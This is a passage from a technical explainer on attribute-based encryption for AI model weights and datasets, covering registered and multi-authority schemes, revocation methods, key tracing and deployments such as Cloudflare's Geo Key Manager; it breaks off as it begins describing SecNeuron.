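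Lewko and Waters's scheme is awkward to deploy. It uses a group whose order is the product of three primes, which makes some operations more than ten times slower. It also needs a trusted party to create the common parameters. Each attribute needs its own public key and may appear only once in a policy. Rouselakis and Waters calculate that an authority with 20 attributes, each used up to ten times in a policy, would need public parameters 200 times as large.

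Their own scheme uses a group of prime order and gives each authority one key pair for all of its attributes. An attribute can be any string of the form "attribute@authority" and can appear as often as the owner likes. Each key has an extra factor that depends on the attribute's name:

K = g^α · H^y · F^t and K′ = g^t,

where F is a hash of the name and t is random. On a 2.4 GHz dual-core machine, with a policy of 12 rows and one of the slower curves, encryption took 0.70 seconds and decryption 0.39 seconds. Waters's single-authority scheme took 0.21 and 0.26 seconds. Neither delay matters beside the time it takes to decrypt a terabyte. The price is a weaker security proof, in which the attacker has to choose every key request and the challenge policy straight after seeing the global parameters.

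### Keys that holders make themselves

In every scheme described so far, someone else makes the holder's key. Registered ABE, which Hohenberger and colleagues introduced, lets holders make their own, as in ordinary public-key encryption. Cass generates a key pair on her machine and sends the public key to a key curator. The curator checks her attributes and combines everyone's public keys into one short master public key, which owners use to encrypt under policies as before.

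The curator holds no secret information. Its calculation uses no randomness, so anyone can repeat it and check the result. To decrypt, Cass uses her secret key and a helper key, a public value that links her key to the current master public key.

Stracovsky, Waters and Wu, in *Pairing-Based Registered ABE for Boolean Formulas with a Linear-Size CRS*, describe a slimmed-down version that shows how this works. It has a fixed number of slots, one for each person, and starts from a public setup string. The string contains e(g, g)^α and g^y, and for each slot i it also contains

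g^(tᵢ), g^(uᵢ) and g^(α + y·tᵢ).

The last of these has the same form as K in Waters's construction, with y in place of a. K is part of a secret key in that construction, but its counterpart here is public, so the scheme keeps outsiders from using it by splitting the encryption exponent s into s₁ + s₂. Recovering the part with s₁ requires a registered person's secret key, and recovering the part with s₂ requires the right attributes.

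The person in slot i picks a number rᵢ as their secret key and publishes g^(rᵢ). The curator multiplies these published values to get g^R, where R is the sum of everyone's secret keys. The header contains g^(s₁y − sR). Cass pairs it with g^(t₃) from her slot and gets e(g, g)^(s₁·y·t₃) multiplied by an unwanted factor that involves all the secret keys in R. She removes her own contribution to that factor with r₃ and everyone else's with her helper key.

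For each attribute, the curator multiplies together the g^(uᵢ) of everyone who lacks it. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cass have slots 1, 2 and 3, and only Ada lacks clearance-high. The public value for clearance-high is then g^(u₁). The owner uses the policy matrix to split s₂ into shares. If λ is the share for clearance-high, the header contains g^(λy − s′u₁) and g^(s′), where s′ is random.

When Cass pairs the first of these with g^(t₃), she gets her share with an unwanted −s′·u₁·t₃ in the exponent. She cancels this term by pairing g^(t₃u₁), which is in her helper key, with g^(s′). Ada gets −s′·u₁·t₁ and would need g^(t₁u₁) to cancel it, but the setup string contains g^(tᵢuⱼ) only for i ≠ j, so she can't remove the term.

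Cass combines her shares into e(g, g)^(s₂·y·t₃) and multiplies by the part with s₁ to get e(g, g)^(s·y·t₃). She then pairs g^s with g^(α + y·t₃), which gives the mask multiplied by this factor, and divides the factor out. Ada and Ben can't pool their results, because their slots have different values of t.

Each helper key needs its own random multiplier. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues show why in *Registered ABE via Predicate Encodings*, using an example with three people. If the three contribute x₁, x₂ and x₃ to the public key, their helper keys without the multipliers would be x₂ + x₃, x₁ + x₃ and x₁ + x₂, respectively. Adding the last two and subtracting the first leaves 2x₁, which person 1 could use to break the whole scheme.

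The curator must also check every public key before accepting it. The helper keys work only if each person supplies the correct g^(tⱼ·rᵢ) for every other slot j, and a saboteur could supply incorrect values. The curator can detect these by using a pairing to check that e(g^(rᵢ), g^(tⱼ)) equals e(g, g^(tⱼ·rᵢ)).

### Adding people one at a time

The slotted scheme combines a full set of keys at once, but companies hire people one by one. Hohenberger and colleagues solve this by running several copies of the scheme, with 1, 2, 4, 8 and more slots. A new person takes the next free slot in every copy. When a copy fills up, the curator publishes its combined key and empties all the smaller copies, whose members now belong to the larger copy.

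| People registered | Current groups | Who needs a new helper key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | person 1 |
| 2 | 1–2 | persons 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 1–2, 3 | person 3 |
| 4 | 1–4 | persons 1 to 4 |
| 5 | 1–4, 5 | person 5 |
| 6 | 1–4, 5–6 | persons 5 and 6 |
| 7 | 1–4, 5–6, 7 | person 7 |
| 8 | 1–8 | everyone |

The group sizes follow the binary digits of the number of people, so seven people form groups of four, two and one. A person gets a new helper key only when their group has at least doubled in size. A system for 1,024 people therefore has eleven copies, and nobody needs more than eleven helper keys over the system's lifetime. Helper keys aren't secret, so anyone can compute and deliver them.

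The owner has to encrypt to every current group, which makes the header up to eleven times as long. The extra length is negligible for a checkpoint. A bigger nuisance is that Cass's helper key may be out of date for a recent file, and she may be offline when she finds out.

### The cost of the setup string

The products tᵢ·uⱼ, which cryptographers call cross terms, make the setup string large. With N slots there are N(N − 1) of them, so 1,024 people need 1,047,552. At roughly 128 bytes per group element, they take up about 130 MB. The setup string in the 2023 scheme of Hohenberger and colleagues also grows with the number of attributes, so a hundred attributes would bring it above 13 GB.

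A developer that stores terabyte checkpoints has room for the long string, which is used in key generation, registration and updates but not in encryption or decryption. However, the string grows with the square of the number of people, and for 100,000 people even one attribute's cross terms would take more than a terabyte. The developer must also choose the maximum number of people in advance.

Stracovsky and colleagues describe how a 2024 scheme shortened the string by making different pairs of slots share a cross term. If tᵢ = τ^i and uⱼ = β·τ^j for secret numbers τ and β, then tᵢ·uⱼ = β·τ^(i+j), which depends only on i + j, so about 2N values would cover every pair. But slots 1 and 3 have the same sum as slot 2 paired with itself, so the string would include t₂·u₂, a product it must leave out.

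The 2024 scheme avoids this by using only exponents of which no three are evenly spaced, such as 1, 2, 4 and 5. Few small exponents meet this condition, so the scheme also needs larger ones. For realistic numbers of people, the string grows roughly as N^1.6, which is a factor of about 59,000 for 1,024 people instead of a million.

Stracovsky and colleagues replace the powers with interpolation polynomials, which also give the recombination weights in Shamir's scheme. Their string grows only in proportion to N, and their scheme supports threshold gates as well as every formula of ANDs and ORs. An earlier scheme with a string of this size supported only policies written as an OR of ANDs.

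In their main scheme, a person's slot label can be any random string, so Cass can make her key without first contacting the curator to agree on a free slot. The basic proof covers only static security. Their proof against an attacker who can make choices as the attack proceeds requires a variant with a fixed maximum policy size, and much of that variant's data grows with the maximum.

### Several curators

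A single curator would still have to handle both the lab's attributes and the government's. *Multi-Authority Registered Attribute-Based Encryption* (Lu, Waters and Wu, 2025) gives each organisation its own curator. Cass registers public keys with both curators under one global identifier, and neither curator holds a secret that could be stolen.

To stop Ada and Gil from pooling their keys, each curator mixes a hash of every registered person's identifier into its combined key. For a policy that joins one attribute from each organisation with AND, the owner raises the lab's value to a random power s₀ and the government's to −s₀. The two results cancel only for a person who has the same identifier and the same slot with both curators. Since s₀ and −s₀ add up to 0, they work like the shares of 0 in Lewko and Waters's scheme.

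Curators who never communicate might put Cass in different slots. Lu and colleagues therefore give every identifier a set of slots, and Cass registers a key for each slot in her set. They choose the sets so that, up to the maximum number of people, no person's set lies within the combined sets of the others. Cass therefore has at least one slot that no one else can take, and it is the same slot with both curators.

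This requires many more slots than people, and the scheme still has a large setup string and a fixed limit on the number of users. The scheme makes most sense for a few organisations that distrust one another and share something valuable. Within one company, a shared master key is much simpler.

### Trusted setup and false registrations

Registered ABE does have a secret, α, at the start. Whoever creates the setup string knows α and can raise e(g^s, g) to the power α to get the mask of any header, which makes α as powerful as a stolen master secret key. But the creator can delete α on the first day, whereas an ordinary key authority must keep its master key, perhaps for decades, to issue keys to new hires.

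Whoever creates the string cannot prove that they have deleted α. Hohenberger and colleagues suggest that several parties could create the string jointly, so that none of them ever knows α. They also note that different systems can reuse one string. Reuse saves work, but anyone who kept α could break every system that used the string.

A dishonest curator can register an invented person with every attribute and keep that person's secret key. Hohenberger and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme can't prevent this, although an outside auditor can always detect it. The auditor can repeat the calculation to confirm that the curator combined the listed keys correctly, but must also check real staff records to confirm that a listed weights engineer exists.

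A false registration does less damage than a stolen master key because it opens only headers that owners encrypt after the registration, and only until somebody notices.

Owners must also be sure they have the right master public key. In ordinary CP-ABE this key stays the same, so a company can build it into its software. In registered ABE it changes whenever someone registers. An attacker could send one owner a substitute key that includes a fake user, then read whatever that owner encrypts, while the curator's own list shows nothing wrong. Owners should therefore take the key from a public log that auditors also check.

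### New hires and old headers

In registered ABE, unlike ordinary CP-ABE, a new engineer can't open checkpoints encrypted before she registered, even if she satisfies their policies. Hohenberger and colleagues guarantee decryption only for ciphertexts made after a person has registered. An older header contains the combined secrets of the people who were registered then, which don't include hers. For the same reason, an engineer who gains a clearance can't use it to open older files.

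Someone who can already open the old header can recover the data key and re-encrypt it under the current master public key. This is quick for one file, but the company would have to repeat it for every stored checkpoint whenever somebody joined. A machine could do this every night, but it would need attributes that satisfy all the policies, and its secret key would be almost as valuable to a thief as a master secret key. The company could also register spare keys in advance and give them to new staff, but whoever held them in the meantime could use them.

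In every system that lets newcomers open old files without changing the header, whoever can issue a newcomer's key could issue the same key to themselves. A developer that wants future staff to read old checkpoints must therefore accept some form of escrow, and can at most divide the power to issue keys among several servers or organisations. Registered ABE suits a group whose members are all known before encryption, such as a few laboratories that share a dataset and don't want any one of them to be able to read everything.

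## Withdrawing access: revocation, policy changes and leaked keys

Adding a reader in CP-ABE takes one new key. Removing a reader is much harder, and people use the word "revocation" for five different events:

- Cass resigns, and her keys should no longer open anything.
- Cass changes jobs. She stops being a weights engineer but keeps her high clearance.
- The owner changes the policy on a stored checkpoint, for example by removing the exception for incident responders.
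- An attribute key leaks, and the company may not know whose it was.
- Cass has already decrypted a checkpoint and kept a copy.

No encryption method can withdraw access from someone who has kept a decrypted copy, because the copy works without a key. A company can only try to prevent such copies, for instance by letting people use decrypted weights only on machines that block copying.

The other events are hard to handle because readers decrypt offline. When an administrator removes Cass from the list in a key management service, her next request fails. In CP-ABE, she decrypts without sending a request, by running a fixed calculation on her key and the header, so the result is the same after she resigns.

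Users also share attributes, so revoking one affects everyone who holds it. Pirretti, Traynor and colleagues (2006), in *Secure Attribute-Based Systems*, point out that an authority revokes attributes rather than users, and can remove a user only by revoking all of that user's attributes. Suppose the company replaces "weights-engineer" with "weights-engineer-2" to exclude one person. If 200 engineers remain, it must issue 200 new keys and replace every old header that uses the retired attribute.

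### Expiry dates

Pirretti and colleagues suggest putting a date in the attribute, as in "Staff Member-December 31st 2006". The authority regularly issues a new version, but only to people who still qualify. With shorter periods, people who leave are cut off sooner, but the authority has to issue more keys. For 200 engineers, monthly renewal takes 2,400 keys a year and daily renewal takes 73,000.

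Bethencourt and colleagues object that the person encrypting and the authority must agree on the exact dates, and that users must store a key for every period. They prefer a single key with a numeric expiry date, encoded in bits the same way as clearance levels. The owner puts the date of encryption in the policy, and a key works only if it expires on or after that date.

Suppose that Cass leaves on 5 March but her key expires on 31 March. She can't open a checkpoint that the owner encrypts on 10 April under "weights-engineer AND expiry at least 10 April". She can open one encrypted on 20 March, after she left, and one from February, because the policy compares her expiry date with the date of encryption and not with today's date. She will be able to open both for as long as their headers exist. Expiry dates therefore protect only files encrypted after the key expires, which may be weeks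 after its holder leaves.

### Key updates that skip the leaver

An authority can also leave users' long-term keys in place and broadcast a short update, perhaps every night, that works for everyone except revoked users. Boldyreva, Goyal and Kumar introduced a method of this kind in 2008, and *Dynamic Credentials and Ciphertext Delegation for Attribute-Based Encryption* (Sahai, Seyalioglu and Waters, 2012) develops it.

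The authority arranges its users as the leaves of a binary tree. For each node, it splits the master exponent α into two random parts. A user's long-term key contains the first part for every node on the path from that user's leaf to the root. The update contains the second part, but only for a set of nodes that together cover every user who has not been revoked.

If person 3 leaves a group of eight, the nodes for persons 1–2, person 4 and persons 5–8 cover everyone else. With the toy value α = 11, the authority might split it into 6 and 5 at the node for persons 5–8. Person 6 has the 6 in a long-term key, gets the 5 from the update, and can combine them during decryption. Person 3 has first parts for the nodes 3, 3–4, 1–4 and 1–8, but the update contains no second parts for these nodes. All the parts stay hidden in exponents, so the authority can publish the update.

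If one of 1,024 people leaves, the update covers ten nodes, whereas issuing separate new keys would require 1,023 of them. Sahai and colleagues give the details for key-policy encryption and leave the CP-ABE version to a longer paper.

*Fast Revocable Attribute-Based Encryption with Data Integrity for Internet of Things* criticises periodic key updates for their communication overhead and for the delay before a revocation takes effect. The overhead matters for small sensors but not for a few hundred engineers, for whom the bigger problems are the delay and the need to carry each update into an isolated cluster. Updates alone also don't stop people who have left from decrypting old files, because their last update still works on everything encrypted up to that date.

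### Revocation lists in the header

The owner can instead write the names of revoked people into the header, as if the policy ended with "AND NOT Cass". This takes effect with the next file the owner encrypts, and nobody else needs a new key. The scheme must prevent holders from removing their identity from their keys.

*Fast Revocable Attribute-Based Encryption* identifies ciphertext growth as the main drawback and describes a variant that adds timestamps to the list so the owner can drop expired entries. For a checkpoint, even 1,000 names at a few hundred bytes each would add well under a megabyte. A more serious problem is that every owner needs a current list when encrypting, and the lists in files encrypted before Cass left don't include her name.

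### Tightening headers already in storage

Sahai and colleagues consider a dismissed employee who kept his key, knows the company's systems and breaks into its storage. While employed, he may have opened only the files he needed, because access logs would have exposed him otherwise. After his dismissal, he can try to decrypt everything his key ever covered.

Their remedy is to let the storage server make the policy on an existing header stricter, using only public information. They call this ciphertext delegation. In Waters's construction it works as follows. The example checkpoint's toy shares are 14 for weights-engineer and 8 for each of the other two attributes, and the owner wants to add "AND employee":

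1. The server picks a random number, say 6.
2. It adds 6 to the weights-engineer share, which becomes 20, or 3 modulo 17. It can do this by multiplying that row by (g^a)^6, without knowing the share.
3. It creates a row for "employee" with the share −6, which is 11 modulo 17.
4. It mixes fresh randomness into the whole header, so that the new header is independent of the old one.

If we ignore the fresh randomness, an employee with Cass's attributes gets 3 + 11 + 8 = 22, which reduces modulo 17 to the secret, 5. Someone without the new attribute gets 3 + 8 = 11. The server can also remove the exception for incident responders by deleting its branch of the OR.

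Nobody can loosen a policy this way. If they could, any outsider could add one of their own attributes to it. To admit more people, someone who can already open the header has to recover the data key and encrypt it again under the new policy.

Adding "employee" to a header's policy doesn't exclude Cass after she resigns, because her old key has that attribute. Sahai and colleagues therefore tighten headers by date and combine this with the nightly key updates. Each night the server moves the date in every header forward one day, without needing to know who has left, and the authority's update lets the remaining staff open the new headers. Cass can't open any of these headers with her last update, however old the file is.

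A simple way to let a header's date move forward is to store one copy for each future date and delete one every night, but ten years would take about 3,650 copies. A binary tree of dates reduces this to at most twelve. In a small system with days 0 to 7, the header on day 3 has one piece for day 3 and one for days 4–7. On day 4 the server deletes the piece for day 3. On day 5 it turns the piece for days 4–7 into one for day 5 and one for days 6–7. The server again needs no secret for this tightening.

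*Fast Revocable Attribute-Based Encryption*, from 2025, gives the owner more direct control. The owner sends the server a short instruction for a particular file, and the server joins a second policy to the existing one with AND. The scheme builds on FABEO, and decryption still takes three pairings when policies don't repeat attributes. It includes a checksum so readers notice if the server damages the header. In tests, revocation was at least 89% faster than in RFAME-DI, an earlier scheme with the same aims. But the new policy may also shut out other people, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. To exclude only Cass, the owner has to find a condition that every other reader meets and she does not.

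All these methods fail if Cass saved the old header or can get it from a backup, because her old key still opens it. The 2025 scheme assumes that the server never gives the original ciphertext to revoked users. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) belongs to a line of work in which someone who has a ciphertext can prove that they deleted it. These proofs rely on quantum states, because anyone can copy an ordinary file before deleting it. They therefore can't yet help with headers on ordinary disks.

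### Servers that take part in decryption

A saved header is useless to Cass if she never had a complete key. The authority can split the component K of her attribute key into two random factors, K₁ and K₂, whose product is K. Cass gets K₁ and the other components, and a server gets K₂. To open a file, she sends the server C′ from the header, and the server returns e(C′, K₂). She multiplies this by e(C′, K₁) to get e(C′, K), then continues decryption as usual.

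When Cass leaves, the server deletes K₂. She immediately loses access to every header, including any she copied, without affecting her colleagues. But nobody can work offline, and the company depends on the server being available. If the server's operator kept a copy of K₂ and gave it to Cass, she would have a full key.

*An Efficient Ciphertext-Policy Attribute-Based Access Control towards Revocation in Cloud Computing* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2013) involves the server less. A manager at the storage provider adds an extra key to each attribute's part of the header and distributes that key through a binary tree to the users who currently hold the attribute. When Cass stops being a weights engineer, the manager changes only that attribute's key, so she can still use her clearance. Some earlier schemes removed users from the whole system when they lost one attribute.

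The scheme by Xie and colleagues improves on Hur and Noh's. Its ciphertexts are about half the size, and the manager does about half the work in each update. However, Xie and colleagues state that their scheme is not secure if the manager colludes with revoked users. They propose dividing the manager's role between two parties, which would make the scheme less efficient.

*Toward Secure and Auditable Data Sharing* (Tian, Fan and Zhang, 2026) presents a scheme that grants and revokes attributes without changing any stored ciphertext, and records the changes on a blockchain for auditors. Leaving the ciphertext unchanged saves work when there are many files. But if Cass once had everything she needed to open the header, she can still open it as long as it stays the same. Such a scheme can stop her only if decryption also requires something the system can later withhold or change.

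### New headers or new data keys for 500 checkpoints

Suppose Cass could open 500 checkpoints of 1 TB each when she left. The company can replace the headers and keep the data keys, or choose new data keys and re-encrypt all the files.

Opening 500 headers and making new ones would take about four minutes on one machine, at the speeds that Rouselakis and Waters measured for Waters's scheme. Re-encrypting the files means reading, decrypting, encrypting and writing 500 TB, which takes about 28 hours at 5 GB/s. The company has to re-encrypt its backups too.

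What Cass kept determines which of these the company needs. The table applies when the company destroys every old version she could still reach.

| What Cass kept | Are new headers enough? | Are new data keys and re-encrypted files enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Her attribute key only | Yes | Yes, but unnecessary |
| Her attribute key and the old headers | No | Yes |
| The data keys | No | Yes |
| The encrypted files, with the old headers and her attribute key, or with the data keys | No | No |
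| The decrypted files | No | No |

The old headers are the easiest to overlook. Each is about a kilobyte, so all 500 total half a megabyte, and no limit on outgoing bandwidth would stop someone from copying them. Cass could have copied the headers of checkpoints she never opened and come back later for the large files.

A company can reduce this risk by keeping headers in a service that logs every download, instead of storing them beside the files. If the log shows that Cass fetched only 12 headers, she could have learned the data keys for only those 12 checkpoints. Re-encrypting them, 12 TB in total, takes 40 minutes. The other 488 checkpoints need only new headers, provided she couldn't have obtained the old ones without being logged, for example from an old backup.

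Cloud providers face the same choice in ordinary envelope encryption. Amazon and Google wrap the data key again and leave the file unchanged. In *Key Rotation for Authenticated Encryption*, Everspaugh, Paterson and colleagues found that this method's guarantees hold only against attackers who have none of the keys, so it gives little protection against a former insider.

Their low-overhead improvement splits the data key into two shares, storing one in the header and the other with the encrypted file. Someone who left after copying only the headers would then lack one share of each key. The data key still never changes, so the improvement doesn't help against someone who has already learned it.

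Everspaugh and colleagues also built ReCrypt, a scheme in which a server replaces the data key completely without gaining access to the file's contents. Their prototype processes about 116 kB/s. At that speed, one checkpoint would take 100 days and all 500 would take 137 years, unless the company divided the work among many processors. They recommend ReCrypt only for short files. Decrypting and re-encrypting checkpoints on a trusted machine is far more practical.

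### Re-encrypting a small part of each file

A company can avoid most of the 28 hours if it encrypts its files from the start with the method in *Mix&Slice for Efficient Access Revocation on Outsourced Data*, by Bacis, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues. The method makes every bit of a ciphertext block depend on every bit of the original block, so a reader who is missing even a small piece of the ciphertext block can't read any of it, even with the key.

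The method cuts a file into large blocks, mixes each one, and divides each mixed block into small pieces. It then groups the pieces by position into fragments, so that one fragment contains the first piece of every block, another contains the second, and so on. To revoke access, the owner picks a fragment at random, encrypts it with a new key and overwrites the old version. Anyone without the new key is then missing one piece of every block.

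If each block has 1,024 pieces of 64 bits, one fragment of a 1 TB checkpoint is just under 1 GB. Overwriting one fragment in each of the 500 checkpoints takes less than two minutes at 5 GB/s. If Cass kept the data keys but not the files, she would have to try up to 2^64 values for each block. The owner can deliver the new key to the remaining staff in a new CP-ABE header, but encryption and decryption are slower because blocks of this size need ten rounds of AES instead of one.

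A leaver can prepare for this by saving fragments. If Cass stored half of them, she has a 1 in 2 chance of having the one the owner overwrites, and a 1 in 32 chance of having all the overwritten fragments after five random overwrites. Bacis and colleagues consider it more efficient for an attacker to store an erasure code, which is extra data that can restore missing pieces. The simplest code is the XOR of all the fragments, which is the size of one fragment and can restore any single missing one.

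Cass could therefore take 1 GB per checkpoint out of the building instead of 1 TB, which weakens the protection from bandwidth limits. The owner can counter this by overwriting more fragments than Cass's code can restore. Overwriting ten fragments in each of the 500 checkpoints would take about 16 minutes in total and would force Cass to take ten times as much data.

*Practical Active Revocation*, by Contiu, Réveillère and Rivière, presents Knob, a system that also re-encrypts small parts of files that users can't predict. Knob runs in the cloud, on many machines with trusted execution environments (hardware-protected areas), so the owner doesn't have to download anything.

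### Removing a member of a quorum

Quorum secret sharing makes departures easier to handle because nobody can decrypt alone. If one member of a 2-of-3 quorum leaves, the other two can refuse to help them decrypt, and no file needs a new header. But the departed member's share is still valid, so a thief who has it needs only one more share to decrypt.

The remaining members can make the old share useless by refreshing their own. They add a random polynomial that is 0 at x = 0, which changes every share but not the secret. In the earlier example, f(x) = 5 + 3x gave the shares 8, 11 and 14. If person 3 leaves and the others add 4x, the new polynomial is 5 + 7x. Person 1 now has 12, and person 2 has 19, which reduces to 2 modulo 17. They can still recover the secret by computing 2·12 − 2 = 22, which reduces to 5.

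If person 3 now combines their old share, 14, with person 1's new share, 12, the recombination weights 10 and 8 give 10·12 + 8·14 = 232, which reduces to 11 instead of the secret, 5. The refresh works only if the remaining members destroy their old shares. If person 1's old share, 8, survives in a backup, person 3 can still combine it with 14 to recover the secret.

Refreshing the key shares doesn't help if a departing member saw the reconstructed key. With threshold decryption, the long-term key never exists in one place, so that member can have kept only the data keys of files that the quorum decrypted.

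### Leaked keys and tracing

If an attribute key leaks and the company knows whose it was, it can treat the leak like a departure and give the owner a new key. It may not need to act urgently on every leak. Pirretti and colleagues note that losing a single attribute doesn't always require revocation, because policies combine several attributes. A leaked key with only "clearance-high" can't open the example checkpoint, even together with Ada's key.

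If the company doesn't know whose key leaked, it may have to replace an attribute for everyone who has it. In the basic schemes, a leaked key reveals little about who leaked it. If an investigator finds someone selling a key for {weights-engineer, clearance-high}, anyone with those two attributes could have made it, including people with additional attributes, because holders can remove attributes from their keys.

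The random exponent t doesn't identify the seller either, because she could have shifted it by a random amount before the sale, even if the authority had recorded g^t for every key it issued. The Delegate algorithm of Bethencourt and colleagues does this automatically. Adding an attribute such as "name: Cass" to her key wouldn't help, because she could remove it.

Traceable schemes put an identifying number in a part of the key that decryption always needs. In one design, the authority has an extra secret exponent b and gives each holder a different number c. Leaving out the parts for attributes, the key consists of c and g^(α/(b+c)), and the header contains g^s and g^(bs). The reader computes

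(g^s)^c · g^(bs) = g^((b+c)s)

and pairs the result with g^(α/(b+c)). The factor b + c cancels, which leaves the mask e(g, g)^(αs). With the toy values α = 11 and s = 5, let b = 1 and c = 3. The key's exponent is 11/4, which is 7 modulo 17. The reader gets 4·5 = 20, which reduces to 3, and 3·7 = 21 reduces to 4, the exponent of the mask.

Cass can't replace her c with another number, because she would need b to compute the matching group element. Anyone who finds the key can read c and look it up in the authority's records.

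She could avoid this by selling a program that decrypts files but hides the key inside it. With stronger schemes, an investigator can identify her by running the program on specially made test headers, as in traitor tracing for quorums. Neither kind of scheme can trace a leaked data key.

Tracing also leaves some doubt about who leaked a key. An authority with the master secret key can make a second key with Cass's number, so either of them could have leaked a key with that number.

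## Encrypting weights, checkpoints and datasets in practice

Before encrypting with CP-ABE, a developer has to decide which data will share a header. Anyone who opens a header gets its data key and can read everything encrypted with that key, so access can't vary among data under one header. Putting less data under each header allows finer access rules but requires more headers.

### Shards, tensors and partitions

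Large checkpoints are usually split into many files, called shards. Suppose the 1 TB checkpoint has 200 shards of 5 GB each. The owner generates a data key for each shard, encrypts the shard with AES and stores a CP-ABE header beside it, so each shard can have its own policy.

The owner of a checkpoint can divide it by purpose and write a separate policy for each part. Besides the weights, a checkpoint contains the optimizer state, a set of running averages that the training program needs to resume a run. An evaluator needs only the weights, while an engineer restarting the run needs both. A company might also let many teams use a base model but restrict an adapter, a small file of weight changes from further training on confidential data. There is rarely a reason to give people different shards of the weights, because a model with a quarter of its layers missing works badly or not at all.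 Datasets divide more naturally than checkpoints, because an engineer can use the web pages in a collection without the medical records.

If all 200 shards have the same policy, one header is enough. The owner puts a single random key in the header and uses it to wrap the 200 data keys with AES. To share only one shard later, the owner would have to make a new header for that shard's data key.

The encryption also has to suit the software that loads the file. In Safetensors, a widely used format for model files, each file starts with an index of its tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up the weights. Software uses the index to load one tensor without reading the others, which it couldn't do if the whole file were encrypted. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an encrypted version of Safetensors that leaves the index readable and encrypts each tensor separately, without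 changing its length or position. However, anyone who copies the file can read the tensors' names and shapes, which reveal much of the model's architecture.

Owners should sign their files as well as encrypt them. Anyone can encrypt under a CP-ABE public key, so an attacker who can write to the storage system could replace a checkpoint with a sabotaged one encrypted under the same policy, and Cass's key would decrypt it normally. In CryptoTensors, the owner signs the index, which includes a checksum for each encrypted tensor. This stops outsiders, but the checksum depends on the tensor's data key, so a dishonest reader with that key can construct altered weights that have the same checksum. Signing an ordinary cryptographic hash of each tensor would prevent this too.

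### Header sizes and speeds

Ladd and colleagues measured Cloudflare's implementation with policies of 50 attributes, far more than most owners would need. On an Apple M1 computer, encrypting took 364 milliseconds and added 19,475 bytes, decrypting took 30.1 milliseconds, and making an attribute key took 701 milliseconds. Cloudflare's *Inside Geo Key Manager v2* (2023) reports that encryption and decryption took about twice as long on an Intel laptop. The code is open source, and Cloudflare's *package abe* (2025) lists it in a release from April 2025.

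The table applies the M1 figures to units of different sizes, with one header for each unit.

| Unit | Number of headers | Total size | Time to open them one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole checkpoint | 1 | 19 KB | 0.03 seconds |
| A shard | 200 | 3.9 MB | 6 seconds |
| A tensor, in a model with 707 of them | 707 | 14 MB | 21 seconds |
| A record, in a dataset of a billion | 1,000,000,000 | 19 TB | 348 days |

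The overhead of a separate header is acceptable for each shard or even each tensor, but too high for each record, even when a short policy keeps the header to a kilobyte. Dataset owners should therefore group records that have the same policy and give each group one header.

For model files, the bulk data takes far longer to process than the headers. When Zhu and colleagues loaded an encrypted tensor of about 300 MiB, AES decryption took 0.055 seconds and the whole load took 0.41 seconds, mostly because their software copied the data several times. At those speeds, a single process would need about 3 minutes to decrypt a terabyte and about 22 minutes to load it, including decryption.

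*Cross-primitive comparison in CP-ABE* (Gasparini, Onofri and colleagues, 2026) tested another library, OpenABE, which implements Waters's scheme. The tests encrypted a 256-bit key under policies that required every attribute listed. With 32 attributes, making an attribute key took about 85 milliseconds on a server, and encryption took about 270 milliseconds. Decryption time grew with the policy and reached 1.3 seconds on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, but even that delay is negligible for somebody opening a checkpoint.

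These results are for systems with a single key authority. In *ABE Cubed*, Argo, Venema and colleagues (2025) note that nobody had implemented the newer schemes that combine several authorities with support for NOT. A lab and a government that wanted such a scheme would have to do more of the engineering themselves.

### Cloudflare's Geo Key Manager

The best evidence that CP-ABE works at scale comes from web security. Cloudflare handles traffic for other companies' websites in more than 400 data centres. To accept an encrypted connection on a customer's behalf, a Cloudflare machine needs the private key for that customer's website. Some customers want these keys used only in certain countries, and Cloudflare enforces this restriction with Geo Key Manager. Its second version runs on Portunus, the CP-ABE system that Ladd and colleagues describe.

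Cloudflare copies its configuration data to every machine so a data centre can keep working when it loses contact with the rest of the network. A central server that released keys on request would have added delay and a single point of failure. Encrypting every customer key separately for each permitted data centre would have required up to several hundred times the storage, and a new data centre couldn't have used any of the existing keys.

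With CP-ABE, every machine stores the same encrypted keys but can open only those that its own attribute key allows. If a machine can't open a key, it forwards the connection request to the nearest data centre that can.

Cloudflare creates one ordinary key pair for each policy, called a policy key, and encrypts the private half with CP-ABE. It then encrypts customers' keys with the public half, so it doesn't need a CP-ABE header for each customer. Most customers choose from the same few policies, so there are far fewer policy keys than customer keys. Machines keep decrypted policy keys in memory, so they rarely have to repeat the slow CP-ABE decryption.

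Policy keys also make replacing the master secret key much faster. Suppose an AI developer has 10,000 checkpoints under 20 policies. At the speeds above, opening and remaking every header would take a little over an hour, while doing the same for 20 policy keys would take about eight seconds. But someone who has learned a policy key can open every file under that policy, including files added later, until the developer creates a new one. Because of that risk, separate headers are the better choice for finished weights, even though replacing the master key then takes about an hour longer.

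During a sample week in December 2022, the old and new versions together handled about 100,000 requests per second. The machines that received the requests handled about 80% of them themselves. Ladd and colleagues' abstract gives a much higher figure for Portunus, millions of requests per second. In Cloudflare's two-day comparison of uptime, availability for websites with US and EU policies fell below 98% at one point under the old version but rarely fell below 99.99% under the new one. Much of the improvement came from letting newer data centres take part, which the old cryptography had prevented.

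According to Cloudflare's documentation page *Geo Key Manager*, updated in August 2026, the new version is still in closed beta, and the first request can take up to a second longer if the nearest permitted data centre is far away.

A small team spent several person-years building Portunus. Ladd and colleagues found it hard to turn a published scheme into working software, and observed that other teams tend to blame unfamiliar cryptography for unrelated faults. Long delays in the old version turned out to come from networking code that forwarded only one request at a time. Cloudflare requires that at least two large data centres can open each customer's key, because a stricter policy could take a website offline. An AI developer could similarly check that at least two people satisfy every policy.

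The closest match in AI is a company that copies model weights to servers in many regions and wants each server to open only the models approved for its region. The key holders are machines, whose attributes rarely change, and a handful of policies would be enough. Theft is worse in AI, however, because stolen weights can't be disabled, whereas a website whose private key leaks can switch to a new key and have the old certificate revoked.

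### SecNeuron: decrypting only part of a model

*SECNEURON* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses CP-ABE to control what customers can do with a model on their own machines. The developer distributes one encrypted model, and each customer can decrypt only the parts needed for permitted tasks. For example, a hospital might be able to use the model for medical question answering but not for code generation. The attacker is the customer, who can inspect and change everything on the machine.

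SecNeuron works with neurons in the model's feed-forward layers. Each neuron has input weights, output weights and a bias, and its activation measures how strongly it responds to a piece of text. The developer prepares the model as follows:

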